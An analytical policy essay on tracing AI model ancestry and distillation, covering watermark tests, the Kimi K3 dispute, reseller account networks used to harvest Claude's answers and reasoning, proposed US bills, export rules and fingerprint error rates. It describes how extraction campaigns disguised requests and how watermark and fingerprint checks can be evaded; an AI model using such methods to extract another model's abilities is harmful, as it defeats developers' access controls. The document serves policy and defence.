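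Those results are for questions close to the training data. The next table shows how the two tests perform in harder conditions, using the one-token mark and allowing a false positive rate of 1%.

| Condition | Students detected, new test | Students detected, older test |
|---|---|---|
| questions from the same maths collection | 100% | 49% |
| school maths questions | 14% | 13% |
| programming questions | 5% | 19% |
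| general chat | 1% | 4% |
| after more training on multilingual maths | 16% | 34% |
| after more training on general reasoning | 1% | 15% |

The new test performs close to chance when the tester asks about the wrong subject, or when the developer has since fine-tuned the student on other text. Developers routinely fine-tune models this way, so many would evade the test without trying. The older test did better in both conditions. A version that uses the student's weights and the exact text it trained on still detected 97% and 82% of the retrained students, but only an authority that could demand both could run it. Storing the student's weights at 8 bits made almost no difference.

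Detection also depends on how much of the training text carries the mark. With a three-token mark, the new test did no better than chance when 10% or less of the text was marked, and it detected more than 90% of student models when 75% was. A positive result therefore weakens the excuse that a developer picked up a few marked answers from the web. It doesn't rule out that the developer trained on a published dataset consisting mostly of the teacher's answers, or on text bought from a reseller.

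Watermarks of this kind do not help much with open models, because whoever runs the model can leave out the special draw. The hobbyist who made D is also unlikely to have marked anything. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) instead builds the mark into the weights of models that send each token through a few of many sub-networks. A Llama student trained on such a model's responses to 40,000 prompts kept the mark. The test flagged 79.2% of the student's passages with one marked teacher and 81.1% with another, compared with 1.4% and 1.3% for students of unmarked teachers. These are percentages of passages, so they do not show how often the test would miss a student altogether.

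### The dispute over Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) called it the largest open-weight model ever released and reported that it nearly matched Anthropic's Fable 5, perhaps the most powerful public model at the time, at a fraction of the cost. Rumours of distillation spread immediately. On 21 July Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a copy of existing models and credited its new architecture, according to *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议* (李, 2026).

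The next day Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot on X of stealing American technology. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that US officials alleged "large-scale, covert industrial distillation" of models including Fable 5. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions could follow within weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In April, Kratsios had sent federal agencies a memo accusing mainly Chinese actors of using proxy accounts and jailbreaks to extract the abilities of American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

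Several AI experts objected that the officials had given no evidence, and some called the accusation political or reckless. They also pointed out that nobody holds copyright in a model's output, which may matter in court but doesn't affect whether Moonshot distilled Fable 5.

Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had gone public on 1 July and K3 had launched on 15 July, so Moonshot would have had to train a frontier model in 15 days. (Anthropic's announcement gives 9 June as Fable 5's first release, so it had also been available briefly before July.) This is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot trained K3 from the start on Fable 5's answers. It is weaker against a late round of fine-tuning, which can be short, and it does not cover earlier Claude models. In February, Anthropic had accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of using some 24,000 fraudulent accounts to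 hold about 16 million exchanges with Claude.

On 27 July, China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations and said that many American companies had themselves distilled Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026). The research centre CSET, which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, notes that the ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. NVIDIA's use of Qwen gives the second claim some support, but Alibaba publishes Qwen's weights for others to use, whereas the American complaint is about closed models and fake accounts.

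On 8 September the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency issued a joint advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. MeriTalk reports that, according to the advisory, the companies have extracted billions of tokens over millions of interactions since late 2024. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. According to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, the advisory lists which models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

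In July, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, would not confirm that Moonshot had distilled anything. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that on 30 September the company accused Moonshot of distillation on a wide scale. *OpenAI dispara contra los creadores de Kimi por supuestamente copiar su IA* (Erard, 2026) reports that OpenAI also said it had disrupted the campaign.

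The advisory makes the American case much more specific than it was in July. Counts of requests and accounts are evidence that somebody collected a model's answers, but they do not by themselves show that Moonshot trained K3 on those answers, or how much K3 improved if it did.

### How much distillation adds to a model's ability

Kobie (2026) reports in *What is AI distillation?* that the American agencies accept distillation as a legitimate technique but consider distilling US models central to China's AI strategy. Shen notes that US officials and AI companies have long attributed the rapid progress of Chinese AI to distillation. But 李 reports that even Dean Ball, who works on strategy at OpenAI and criticised K3 on other grounds, conceded that distillation could not account for K3's performance.

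Toner (2026) testified to the US Senate that companies routinely distil their own best models into cheaper ones, such as Google's Gemini Flash. These companies have the teacher model's probabilities and can generate as much text from it as they like, whereas an outsider has only the answers it can obtain.

The detection experiments give some idea of how much a model can gain from training on another's answers alone. Training on just 1,000 of GPT-OSS's solutions raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on a hard maths test from 39.8% to 53.4%. Yet five of the 24 students that Rawat and colleagues trained did not improve on both of their maths tests. In the Meta experiment, students trained on solutions from the same teacher scored between 1% and 91% on school maths, depending mostly on which model they started from. A teacher's answers seem to add a lot to an already capable model but very little to a weak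 one. However, the students had at most about 8 billion weights, compared with K3's 2.8 trillion.

The number of tokens is a poor guide to their effect. Huang said that one of K3's training techniques gets as much out of 20 trillion tokens as other methods get out of 40 trillion. If K3 trained on about 20 trillion, 20 billion tokens of Claude's answers would be a thousandth of its data. They might have little effect if they were spread through the whole of training, but could have a large one if they were used in a final round of fine-tuning on difficult problems.

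K3's weights are public, so an investigator should be able to learn more about it by comparing it with Moonshot's earlier K2.5 and measuring how much better K3 predicts text by Claude or GPT. According to Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, Anthropic watermarks only the text of Claude models released from August 2026 onwards, so watermarks are unlikely to help. The comparison would miss anything that K2.5 had already learned from the same teachers, and it would work badly without the teachers' full reasoning. Anthropic and OpenAI have that reasoning and could let an independent laboratory run the test on it, with other companies' models as controls, and publish the scores without the text.

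## Intermediaries that break the chain, and who can check them

A model can pass through several parties between its original developer and its final user, and any of these intermediaries can omit the record of its parent models. Some do so by accident, for example by uploading a compressed copy without naming the original. Others do so deliberately because they have something to hide. In both cases, an investigator has to rely on evidence that the intermediary did not control.

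### Six breaks in a chain

| What happens | Counterpart in finance | Evidence that survives |
|---|---|---|
| Someone republishes a model without naming its parent | a nominee, whose name replaces the owner's | the weights, which still match the parent's |
| An account or company releases a model and then disappears | a shell company | the weights, and the hub's records of sign-up and upload |
| Someone merges several parents | a fund that pools many investors' money | the shared base, and each parent's share if the investigator has the right candidates |
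| A developer distils a model that was itself distilled | a chain of shell companies | access logs and training text at each step, and perhaps faint traces in behaviour |
| A company offers its model only as an online service | a fund that does not report its holdings | the service's answers, and its host's records |
| The developer is in a country outside the rules | a secrecy jurisdiction | any published weights, and the records of suppliers and customers elsewhere |

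Republishing hides a model's origin least, because the republished model still contains its parent's weights. If the republisher left the file unchanged, its hash also matches the original's.

When an account disappears, the model's ancestry can still be traced, but nobody is left to answer for the model. If the hobbyist closed the account that released D, a scan of D would still lead to A. But nobody could ask the hobbyist to test D for a backdoor, and only the hub's records would connect D to a person.

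Repeated distillation removes the most evidence. Suppose Company 5 trains model F from new random weights on text generated by model E, which had learned from model D. F shares no weights with D or E, and nobody knows whether a test of F's behaviour could detect D's indirect influence. Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* cites an analysis arguing that this kind of spread is already happening in China, where abilities that a few laboratories extracted from American models pass to others through open-weight releases. Restrictions on named companies cannot easily reach those later models. F may also have learned very little from D, in which case the missing link matters less.

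When a service hides its model's weights, its suppliers may still have evidence of the model's origin. Cursor's users had to work out for themselves that Composer 2 came from Kimi, but Fireworks AI, whose platform Cursor used, presumably had records of this. A regulator may also be unable to get a foreign developer's training records, but it can question the developer's suppliers and customers in its own country.

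### Resold accounts

Closed models have a further intermediary, the account reseller. Anthropic does not sell access to its Claude models in China. In September 2025, it also barred businesses anywhere in the world that are more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies from unsupported regions (*Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions*, 2025). This private rule is slightly looser than the American sanctions rule, which also covers businesses that are exactly 50% owned. However, Anthropic's terms also refer to control more generally, so a half-owned joint venture might still be barred. A reseller gets around the rule because Anthropic checks the account holder, who is not the real user.

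In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories of extracting Claude's abilities through resold access. It counted over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The resellers spread traffic across Anthropic's service and other companies' cloud platforms, and replaced each account Anthropic banned. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the laboratories' requests with those of unrelated customers.

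| Laboratory | Exchanges | Main targets | Evidence that Anthropic cites |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading answers, inoffensive replies to politically sensitive questions | shared payment methods, synchronised timing, and request metadata that led to individual researchers |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | coding, tool use, operating a computer, vision | metadata that matched senior employees' public profiles |
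| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding, tool use | metadata, infrastructure, and timing that matched its public product plans |

Anthropic also compared network addresses, and in some cases other companies had seen the same actors on their platforms. It expressed high confidence in all three attributions.

The average account made about 670 exchanges, few enough to pass for an ordinary customer's. Anthropic could see the campaigns when it looked at accounts together. One typical prompt was a request for expert data analysis with complete reasoning, which is harmless by itself, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times.

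Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. When Anthropic launched a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Honest customers also switch to new models quickly, so the switch is weak evidence without the rest of the pattern.

Access logs can record things that no test of the finished model would find. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek had Claude grade answers so that the grades could guide reinforcement learning. A student model can be trained this way without using any sentences Claude wrote, so a test for shared phrasing would have little to detect. But the logs end when the customer receives the answer, so they can't show what the customer did with it.

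Anthropic described its evidence without publishing the underlying records, so outsiders could not check the attributions. It also had an interest in the conclusion, and used the disclosure to argue for export controls on chips. Other American companies made similar accusations that month. According to TechInformed, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was routing requests through third parties to disguise their origin, and Google reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts aimed at Gemini's reasoning. In April a White House memo referred to the government's own information about such campaigns. Just Security still noted that the debate had rested on disclosures by the targeted companies, and that the public record did not show how heavily any one laboratory relied on distillation.

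In the later dispute over Kimi K3, Moonshot addressed how it had trained the model but not who had used the accounts. China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations. A different criticism is that the accusers took other people's work first. Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*, notes that media organisations and artists are suing American AI companies for training on their work without permission or payment. Those lawsuits are relevant to whether the complaint is fair, but not to whether the attributions are right.

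### Tighter checks on accounts

Anthropic first tightened checks on the educational, security-research and start-up accounts that resellers had exploited most. In April it began asking some consumers for a government ID and a live selfie, according to Gadget Review's *Claude Users Could Be Forced to Verify With Government ID*. An outside firm, Persona, collects and holds these for Anthropic. The ID check makes mass registration harder but, like Britain's identity checks for company owners, does little to stop people from letting others use their names.

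Another measure harmed honest users more directly. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June, hidden safeguards altered the model's answers to requests that looked like distillation. WinBuzzer (2026) reports that researchers objected because they could be evaluating a weakened model without knowing it. Anthropic apologised and switched to a visible safeguard, which passes suspicious requests to an older model. The company said in its apology, reproduced in Willison (2026), that it had hidden the safeguards because users can probe visible ones, so those take longer to make robust.

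Later measures protect the reasoning that Claude writes before its answer. Customers receive this reasoning in encrypted form and send it back as the conversation continues. Distillers could get Claude to reveal it by changing earlier parts of the conversation. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that on several recent models, accounts created since 31 August 2026 can no longer keep the reasoning if they make such changes. The restriction also covers accounts on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds, and on the newest models it applies to every account that uses the API. Some models also accept reasoning only from the account that produced it or a linked account, so resellers can't easily move a conversation to a new account after a ban.

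Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the company's defences have cut the amount of data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. The company can measure only the extraction it detects, so the true reduction could be smaller. The value of the harvested data may also have fallen by less than the amount. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许) reports that a student model trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on a programming test, while one trained only on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%.

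Some outside evidence suggests that the defences work. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that the Chinese company Z.AI is behind schedule on its next flagship model. An anonymous source attributed the delay partly to better safeguards against distillation.

Blocking extraction has drawbacks for both Anthropic and its customers. 许 reports that Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts and turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic. The classifier that blocks extraction has a false positive rate below 0.1%. If that is a rate per request, it would wrongly refuse fewer than 1,000 of every million innocent requests, and Anthropic has charged for refused requests since 24 September. Some developers have also had to rewrite their software. Anthropic acknowledged that companies in the industry have an incentive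 to do nothing, because distillers are paying customers. *Global Shell Games* describes company-formation firms in a similar position.

### Two American bills

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* would add government penalties to these private checks. The bill defines a "fraudulent account network provider" as a foreign entity that knowingly and intentionally supplies accounts through which an "entity of concern" can use a closed American model despite the owner's location restrictions. Entities of concern include anyone in China or Russia and any foreign company whose ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The bill exempts services that only disguise a user's location to support free expression.

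This definition is broader than its name suggests. It would cover a foreign reseller who knowingly sold ordinary Claude access to students in Beijing, even if the reseller used no false identities and the students distilled nothing, but it would not cover an American reseller. An independent reseller in a third country might meet the definition and still not be subject to the bill's financial sanctions, which apply only to entities of concern.

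The bill treats distillation separately, as a "model extraction attack". This means extracting a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model, where the user also gets round access controls, uses false credentials, or breaks terms that specifically forbid such use. Any one of these is enough. An authority may infer the purpose from the circumstances, including:

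- the volume, pattern or timing of the requests
- their concentration on particular abilities
- coordinated use of several accounts
- a match with the development schedule of another model.

Anthropic's account of MiniMax has all of these features. But a company that tests models professionally might also send many similar requests about one ability. The inference establishes only the purpose, so the authority would still have to show a breach of access rules or terms.

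The bill would give the government 180 days to identify attackers and account suppliers. The government would then maintain a public "AI Model Extraction Attackers List", limited to those who had conducted or directed attacks in the past year. A reseller that only supplied accounts would not appear on it, but could be added to the Entity List, which restricts exports. The same applies to an affiliate, defined by direct or indirect ownership totaling 50% or more. Just Security argues that this wording anticipates evasion through nominally separate companies. The definition would cover a subsidiary, but not a new company that an employee or friend owned on paper. The bill also doesn't specify how to count indirect stakes, and multiplying the stakes along a chain of companies can give a different result from checking whether each one reaches 50%.

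The U.S. Senate's *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act of 2026*, known as the BLADE Act, uses nearly the same definitions but gives officials less choice.

| | House bill, as introduced | BLADE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List | a committee of agencies votes on each case | the Commerce Department must add everyone it identifies |
| Attacks before the first assessment | do not count towards listing | count towards listing |
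| Related companies | affiliates | subsidiaries |
| Freezing of assets | the President may order it | the President must order it |
| Waiver | not needed, since both penalties are optional | the President may waive either penalty after explaining to Congress why this is in the national interest |

The first assessment would therefore matter much more under the Senate bill. Under the House bill, the campaigns Anthropic disclosed in February could lead to frozen assets but not, on the natural reading, to an Entity List decision. Just Security prefers optional sanctions because a president can offer to withhold them if a laboratory stops. BLADE's waiver leaves some room for such a bargain. *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act* (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty, 2026) describes the bill as authorising penalties, but the bill's text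 makes them mandatory.

Neither bill appears to have become law as of December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the House bill 43 to 0 on 22 April, after moving most duties from the State Department to Commerce, according to IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks*. Hansen (2026), in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*, was still urging Congress to pass it on 15 November. The Senate bill's last listed action was its referral to the Banking Committee on 5 August. A third bill, introduced in the House in October, would only have the government's standards institute write voluntary guidance. Johnson points out that the institute would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from ordinary sharing between developers.

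Some supporters of the House bill fear that it would discourage research. In *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, Maldonado objects that the bill relies on terms of service, private contracts that companies can change and that often forbid harmless conduct. She would penalise only account fraud combined with systematic extraction. She also asks for explicit protection for academic research, security testing and open-source development, and for a public summary of the evidence behind each name on the attackers list.

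The objection has a firm basis in the text. Under both bills, any foreign person who conducts an extraction attack becomes a person or entity of concern, wherever they live. A Swiss researcher who trained a small student model on Claude's answers, against Anthropic's terms, would meet the definition even without opening a false account. A committee that votes on each case would probably ignore the researcher, but under BLADE, the Commerce Department would have to add them to the Entity List if its assessment identified them, unless the President issued a waiver. Requiring account fraud, as Maldonado suggests, would exclude the researcher and still cover the February campaigns, which all used fraudulent accounts.

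### What gatekeepers can see

| Gatekeeper | Can see | Usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Model hub | weights, declared parents, the account that uploaded them | the training, and any model that nobody uploads |
| Cloud host | who pays, which machines they use, when and how much | the purpose of a job, or the customers behind a reseller |
| Interface provider | requests, answers, payments, network addresses | what customers do with the answers |
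| Large deployer | its contract with the supplier, and how the service behaves | the supplier's weights and training records, unless the contract grants access |

A hub could check parentage with little computing power. *modelDNA* takes two minutes per model on a laptop, so scanning 100,000 new models a month would take about 3,300 hours, the equivalent of roughly five computers running day and night. Handling disputes would take more effort. If the scan wrongly contradicted 1% of the declarations, the hub would face 1,000 complaints a month, many from hobbyists. The hub would do better to ask the publisher to explain than to block the upload. The scan also would not detect distilled models such as E.

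Interface providers have the best evidence of distillation, but checking customers at scale is hardest for them. A duty to verify every customer would burden millions of people who use the service for ordinary tasks such as writing an email. A duty that started at, say, 10,000 exchanges per account would spare them, but it would also miss the accounts in the February campaigns, which averaged 670 exchanges each. So the threshold would have to apply to groups of accounts that share payment details, addresses or timing. Providers would then have to analyse more of their customers' data, which would reduce privacy somewhat.

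They would also need to share information, because a distiller banned by one company can go to another. Just Security reports that American laboratories share little information about distillation because they are unsure what antitrust law allows competitors to exchange. It recommends official guidance, followed by a legal exemption for sharing narrow security information, like the one Congress created for cyberattacks in 2015. IAPS also criticises the House bill for not addressing this problem.

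Cloud hosts could confirm who paid for a training run, and a training attestation would make that evidence more precise. Screening also burdens them. Just Security expects Entity List decisions to impose significant checks on cloud companies, interface intermediaries and model platforms that deal with listed laboratories or their affiliates. Freezing assets would go further and raise hard questions for American companies that have built products on those laboratories' open-weight models.

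Large deployers know least about a model, but they can refuse to buy it. The US Department of Defense may soon have to refuse some models. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the department from using models associated with ten Chinese companies. The ban would also cover models whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from those models through fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. This wording is much clearer than the undefined "successor" in the current law, although "substantially" is open to dispute. A separate House bill, the China FIREWALL Act, would extend a similar ban to all federal agencies and to software built on the restricted models. Both bills were still proposals in October.

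A contractor facing such a ban would have to ask its suppliers where their models came from. Suppliers that want its business would have a reason to answer, much as investment funds that want banks' money have a reason to report their holdings. A false declaration would also breach a contract, which is easier to act on than a blank field on a public website.

### A duty based on the ultimate parent

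One American rule already makes sellers consider who owns their customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes controls that took effect on 19 November 2026 and apply to advanced AI chips anywhere in the world. A company needs a licence to export or transfer these chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide significant computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. The same applies if the customer's ultimate parent is headquartered there.

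"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An Nvidia H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that work as one are counted together, so an operator cannot stay below the threshold by spreading a customer's computing across several sites. The rule also covers later changes in how chips are used, even if the company holding them played no part in the original export. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

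The ultimate-parent test is simpler than a 50% rule in one respect, because the seller needs to know only which company is at the top of the corporate chain and where it is headquartered. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese laboratory is covered however many companies stand between them. An independent Singapore company with Chinese founders but no Chinese parent is not covered unless it rents the machines for a customer who is. The rule covers computing provided "to or for" the listed customers, so it could reach a broker. Such brokers seem to exist. The Business Times mentions a New York Times report that the company Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips in a Malaysian data centre for Alibaba.

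The rule applies only to sellers with "knowledge", but in American export law this includes deliberately avoiding the facts. That gives sellers some reason to investigate, though a weaker one than Basel's 1,250% risk weight, which applies even if the bank has made an honest effort.

It is too early to judge the rule's results. Anonymous sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or longer if it loses all overseas computing. Even if that forecast is right, the delay would show that the rule can restrict training, but not that sellers can reliably identify the customers behind a broker.

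### Private copies

Chips suit this kind of control because, unlike weights, they are physical, expensive and concentrated in large data centres. The November rule removed the export classification for certain AI model weights. The Biden administration had created that classification in January 2025 as part of a broader rule that the Trump administration never enforced.

Anyone who downloads A can copy it to a private disk, fine-tune it on their own machines and give the result to another company without any hub, cloud host or interface provider seeing this. Training an adapter for a small model takes only one good graphics card, so a limit on large-scale computing wouldn't affect it. The model becomes visible again if someone uploads it, sells a service based on it or rents a large cluster to train it further.

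A duty to verify parent models can work at those points, and it will cover most models that reach the public. It can't cover a company that receives a private copy of C and uses it only internally. That company will learn of a backdoor in A only if it knows what C was made from, or if it scans its copy after a public warning.

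## From evidence to a finding of responsibility

A supervisor can scan models when they reach the public, but a scan only produces a similarity score. The supervisor must decide how high that score has to be before questioning a company, ordering it to act or fining it.

### Error rates in a large search

Suppose a supervisor screens 1,000,000 models, and 10,000 of them (1%) have a concealed parent. A test that catches 95% of these will find 9,500. The number of false accusations among the other 990,000 models depends on the test's false positive rate.

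| False positive rate | True accusations | False accusations | Share of accusations that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,500 | 9,900 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 9,500 | 99 | 99% |

A test that correctly clears 99% of innocent models would still produce more false accusations than true ones, because innocent models outnumber guilty ones by 99 to 1.

Most published trials are far too small to show that a fingerprint's false-positive rate is as low as 0.01%. *modelDNA* made no errors on 107 unrelated pairs. If the true rate is f and the pairs are independent, the probability of that result is (1 − f)¹⁰⁷, which falls to 5% when f is about 2.8%. The trial therefore rules out, with 95% confidence, only rates above 2.8%. At that rate the supervisor would make nearly 28,000 false accusations. Showing a rate of 0.01% in the same way would take about 30,000 unrelated pairs with no errors.

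*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed et al., 2025) avoids this problem by generating its own comparisons. The order of the neurons inside a layer is arbitrary, so ordinary training is exactly as likely to produce a reordered copy of model A as A itself. The test makes many randomly reordered copies of A and measures how well the suspect model matches A and each copy. If the suspect is independent of A, A will match it better than all of 9,999 copies only one time in 10,000. The supervisor can therefore choose the false positive rate in advance. If the suspect descends from A, their neurons are normally still in the same order, and A matches it much better than the copies do.

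The method found all 69 related pairs among 210 pairs of models. The guarantee depends on how A's developer trained A, not on anything the suspect model's developer did. Reordering a model's neurons after fine-tuning can hide its origin from the test but cannot produce a false match. Like other comparisons of weights, the test does not show which model came first, and it classifies distilled models that started from new random weights as independent.

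A false positive rate applies to each comparison, and a search involves many comparisons per model. If the supervisor checks every model against 37 possible parents, the number in *modelDNA*'s reference set, a rate of 0.01% per comparison leads to about 3,700 false accusations instead of 99. Getting back to 99 would require a rate of about one in 370,000.

Borrowing a cut-off from an earlier study is riskier still. Tang and colleagues, who proposed the layer-to-layer fingerprint, tested an older method that compares models' internal representations directly and treats scores below 0.5 as a sign that models are unrelated. They applied it to seven models, none derived from another, and all 21 pairs scored between 0.61 and 0.80, even after they corrected a bias in the measure. When they gave the same models random weights, most pairs scored between 0.31 and 0.54, so training itself seems to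 make unrelated models more alike.

### A ladder of evidence

A supervisor can limit the damage from false positives by using a score to open an inquiry but not to decide its outcome. The supervisor would need stronger evidence for each more serious step.

| Evidence | What it justifies |
|---|---|
| A screening score | A private question to the publisher |
| A second method that measures something different | An audit of checkpoints and training records |
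| Checkpoints or records that show the descent | An order to correct the register, test the model and warn its users |
| An admission, or documents showing that the publisher knew | A penalty |

The second method is only useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose both tests have a false positive rate of 1%. If their errors are unrelated, only 99 of the 9,900 innocent models that fail the first test will also fail the second. If the second test repeats half of the first one's errors, 4,950 will fail both. Two tests of behaviour could easily share errors, because Wu and colleagues found that models trained on the same text resemble each other, including one with a different basic architecture. A test of weights and a test of behaviour make a better pair, though requiring a model to fail both would also miss more guilty models, about 10% instead of 5% if the tests' misses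 are unrelated.

For an audit, the developer has to hand over checkpoints, the copies of the weights that it saved during training. An inspector can check whether the earliest one looks random and whether the dates and computing bills match the training logs. The inspector can also rerun a short stretch of training to see whether one checkpoint leads to the next. An audit costs far more than a scan, so a supervisor should not demand one based on a single score.

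A penalty requires proof that the publisher knowingly made a false declaration, since an honest mistake needs only a correction. A training script that loads the parent model's weights would be enough, even without a confession. A publisher who admits the parent when first asked should have to do little more than correct the entry, because otherwise few would admit anything.

The supervisor can issue safety warnings before the evidence supports a finding of responsibility. If model A has a backdoor, the supervisor should warn the publisher of every model the scan flags, without waiting for a second test.

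### Two Korean cases

Two disputes in South Korea in January 2026 show why the later steps matter. The government was funding five teams to build AI models from scratch. On 1 January Ko Seokhyun, the head of another AI company, claimed that one team, Upstage, had derived its Solar Open 100B from the Chinese company Zhipu AI's GLM-4.5-Air. According to Asia Business Daily's *Upstage AI Plagiarism Controversy Settled*, he cited a 96.8% similarity between some of the two models' LayerNorm parameters, which are short lists of scaling factors.

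Upstage's chief executive, Kim Sunghoon, replied that these parameters would be similar in any two language models. The parameters are mostly positive numbers of similar size, and two lists of such numbers always have a high cosine similarity. For example, (1.0, 1.2, 0.9) and (1.1, 1.0, 1.0) score 0.99, although neither comes from the other. On 2 January Kim showed training logs and checkpoints to about 70 people from industry and government, and about 2,000 more watched online, according to the news site Digital Today. Ko apologised the next day. He said he had gone public before cross-checking his claim because the model mattered to the whole country.

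The other case began with a similar kind of score. Lee (2026) reports in *Will Naver's Sovereign Model Address the Technological Sovereignty Controversy?* that an analysis circulating among developers put the cosine similarity between the vision encoders of a Naver model and Alibaba's Qwen at 99.51%. A vision encoder converts images into numbers that the rest of the model can process. Naver admitted using Alibaba's encoder. Digital Today's *From scratch debate shakes Korea's sovereign AI foundation model project* reports that the government dropped Naver from the project on 15 January, although its model had passed the performance tests. The vice minister responsible, Ryu Jemyung, pointed out that Naver's own technical report mentioned the encoders.

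Both accusations rested on scores above 95%, but only one was right. Upstage used its training records to disprove the accusation against it, while an admission and a published document confirmed the one against Naver. If Ko had asked Upstage privately, he would probably have got the same answer without making a public accusation.

### The standard in the Model Provenance Constitution

The Model Provenance Constitution, the definition of descent that Cisco published, also sets a standard of proof. It accepts three kinds of evidence that one model descends from another:

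- official documentation in which the releasing organisation names the parent and the method
- verification of checkpoints, by matching hashes, comparing layers or reproducing the derivation
- authoritative analysis by a third party, either peer-reviewed or widely cited.

Under this standard, similar architectures or names are explicitly insufficient to establish descent. Chang and colleagues add that statistical similarity between weights may trigger further inquiry but does not establish descent by itself. They followed the standard in their study of Nemotron, where they used NVIDIA's documentation to decide which models descended from Qwen and used fingerprints only to check whether the measurements agreed.

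The Constitution's default is to label two models independent if the evidence is ambiguous. Cisco argues that a false positive leads immediately to a licensing accusation or a security alert, while manual reviews and licence audits will catch a false negative. The point about false positives is sound, but relying on reviews and audits to catch false negatives is optimistic, because nobody reviews most of the models on Hugging Face by hand.

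Cisco's fingerprinting software misclassified four of 111 test pairs, according to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026). All four involved drastic changes, such as distilling a 12-layer model into one with four narrower layers. The software correctly classified independent reproductions such as OpenLLaMA as unrelated. Its known errors are therefore mostly failures to detect related models, which is consistent with Cisco's preference but gives someone trying to evade detection some idea of how to do it.

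Parts of the standard are too loose for a regulator. "Comparing layers" could mean almost any of the published fingerprints, and a widely cited analysis can be wrong. The paper that accused Huawei of copying Qwen became famous within days. A regulator could tighten the third kind of evidence by requiring an independent laboratory to repeat the analysis.

### Hearing the accused

Naver's case shows how an accused company can lose its chance to reply. Naver argued that it had its own encoder and that the borrowed one played only a small part in the project. Asia Business Daily's *Fate Determined by Originality Criteria* (2026) reports that the government did not consider this explanation because Naver submitted it after the evaluation had begun. The teams then had ten days to object to the results. Naver had admitted the main fact, so an earlier explanation might have changed nothing, but in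 a disputed case such an explanation could be decisive.

The government also promised more detailed guidance on "from scratch" only after the decision. A supervisor should define the prohibited link before looking for violations, particularly when a model contains parts with different origins.

A fair procedure would begin with a private letter to the developer giving the score, the scores of unrelated models on the same test, and the exact version of the software. The developer needs enough time to repeat the test and find old records. Ten days may be enough for a large company, but a hobbyist could need a month. *modelDNA* makes repetition fairly easy, because anyone can rerun a comparison using the same version of its reference database. In the dispute over Pangu and Qwen, by contrast, no neutral party repeated the analysis.

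Secret evidence is sometimes unavoidable. A closed developer will not publish its weights to prove that somebody copied them, and an interface provider's logs contain other customers' data. Publishing every test question would help evaders train against the test. Hacker and Holweg suggest that a developer could show confidential evidence about a model's faults to a neutral third party bound by a non-disclosure agreement. The same arrangement would work for evidence of a model's ancestry. The examiner could publish the method and its error rates, tell the accused company what the hidden evidence appears to show, and put the company's questions to the accuser. Even so, a penalty should not rest entirely on evidence that the accused company could not test.

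The accuser should not run the decisive test. *FIT-Print* (2025) describes how a dishonest developer could exploit fingerprints made of chosen inputs and expected responses. The developer designs one that many independent models will also match, registers it with a trusted body to get an early date, and later claims a competitor's model as its own. *False Claims against Model Ownership Resolution* (2023) raised the same danger. *Instructional Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2024) proposes that a third party register each fingerprint, check that it is unique and not generic, and treat unregistered claims as forged. The registrar should also test every fingerprint on a large set of independent models before accepting it, because a date alone would not expose the fraud.

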